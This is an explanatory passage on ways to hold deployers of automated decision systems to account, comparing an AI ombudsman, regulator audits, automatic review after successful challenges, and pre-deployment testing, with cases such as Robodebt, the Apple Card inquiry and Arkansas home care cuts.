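An ombudsman costs the complainant much less than a court. Pi and Proctor support a proposal by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, for an AI ombudsman who would settle disputes, direct people to the right regulator and tell the government what kinds of harm people report. Those reports to government could bring together complaints that look trivial on their own. But ombudsmen depend heavily on what others tell them, and officials misled Australia's ombudsman during Robodebt. In Finland, police used Clearview's software in 2020 to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse. The people affected could hardly have complained, because they did not know about the search. The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered the police to inform them, but only after the police had reported the breach themselves.

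A regulator can use an audit to test a suspicion that no complainant could settle. In 2019 several couples reported that Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card credit card, had given the wife a much lower credit limit than her husband, and that appeals had not helped. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. The complaints were still useful because they prompted the investigation and exposed poor explanations and customer service.

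Audits and complaints also tend to find different faults. Suppose an auditor checks 100 refusals chosen at random from 10,000 and recognises any fault in them. The auditor has a 98 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 400 of the 10,000 people, but only about a 4 percent chance of finding one that affects four. If each of those four people has a one in four chance of complaining, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one will.

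Automatic review would require a deployer to search for the same error in other cases whenever somebody wins a challenge. British financial firms already have to look for common causes in the complaints they receive, and their regulator advises them to consider customers who had the same problem but did not complain. The replacement of A-level grades in 2020 went further by covering every student, including those who had not protested. Pi and Proctor point out that it could not undo the distress or restore the opportunities that students lost through the delay. Automatic review also works poorly when the deployer records the wrong cause, or settles a case to avoid admitting the cause.

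Testing a system before use can prevent harm that people would otherwise have to complain about. A tester can run thousands of invented applications that differ only in age or sex, which would have caught iTutorGroup's rule in minutes. But the company that wants to sell or use the system often pays for the test and may choose one that the system will pass. Tests can also miss errors introduced later. Arkansas could have tested the home care formula thoroughly and still cut Ethel Jacobs's hours, because its supplier installed a version that left out diabetes.
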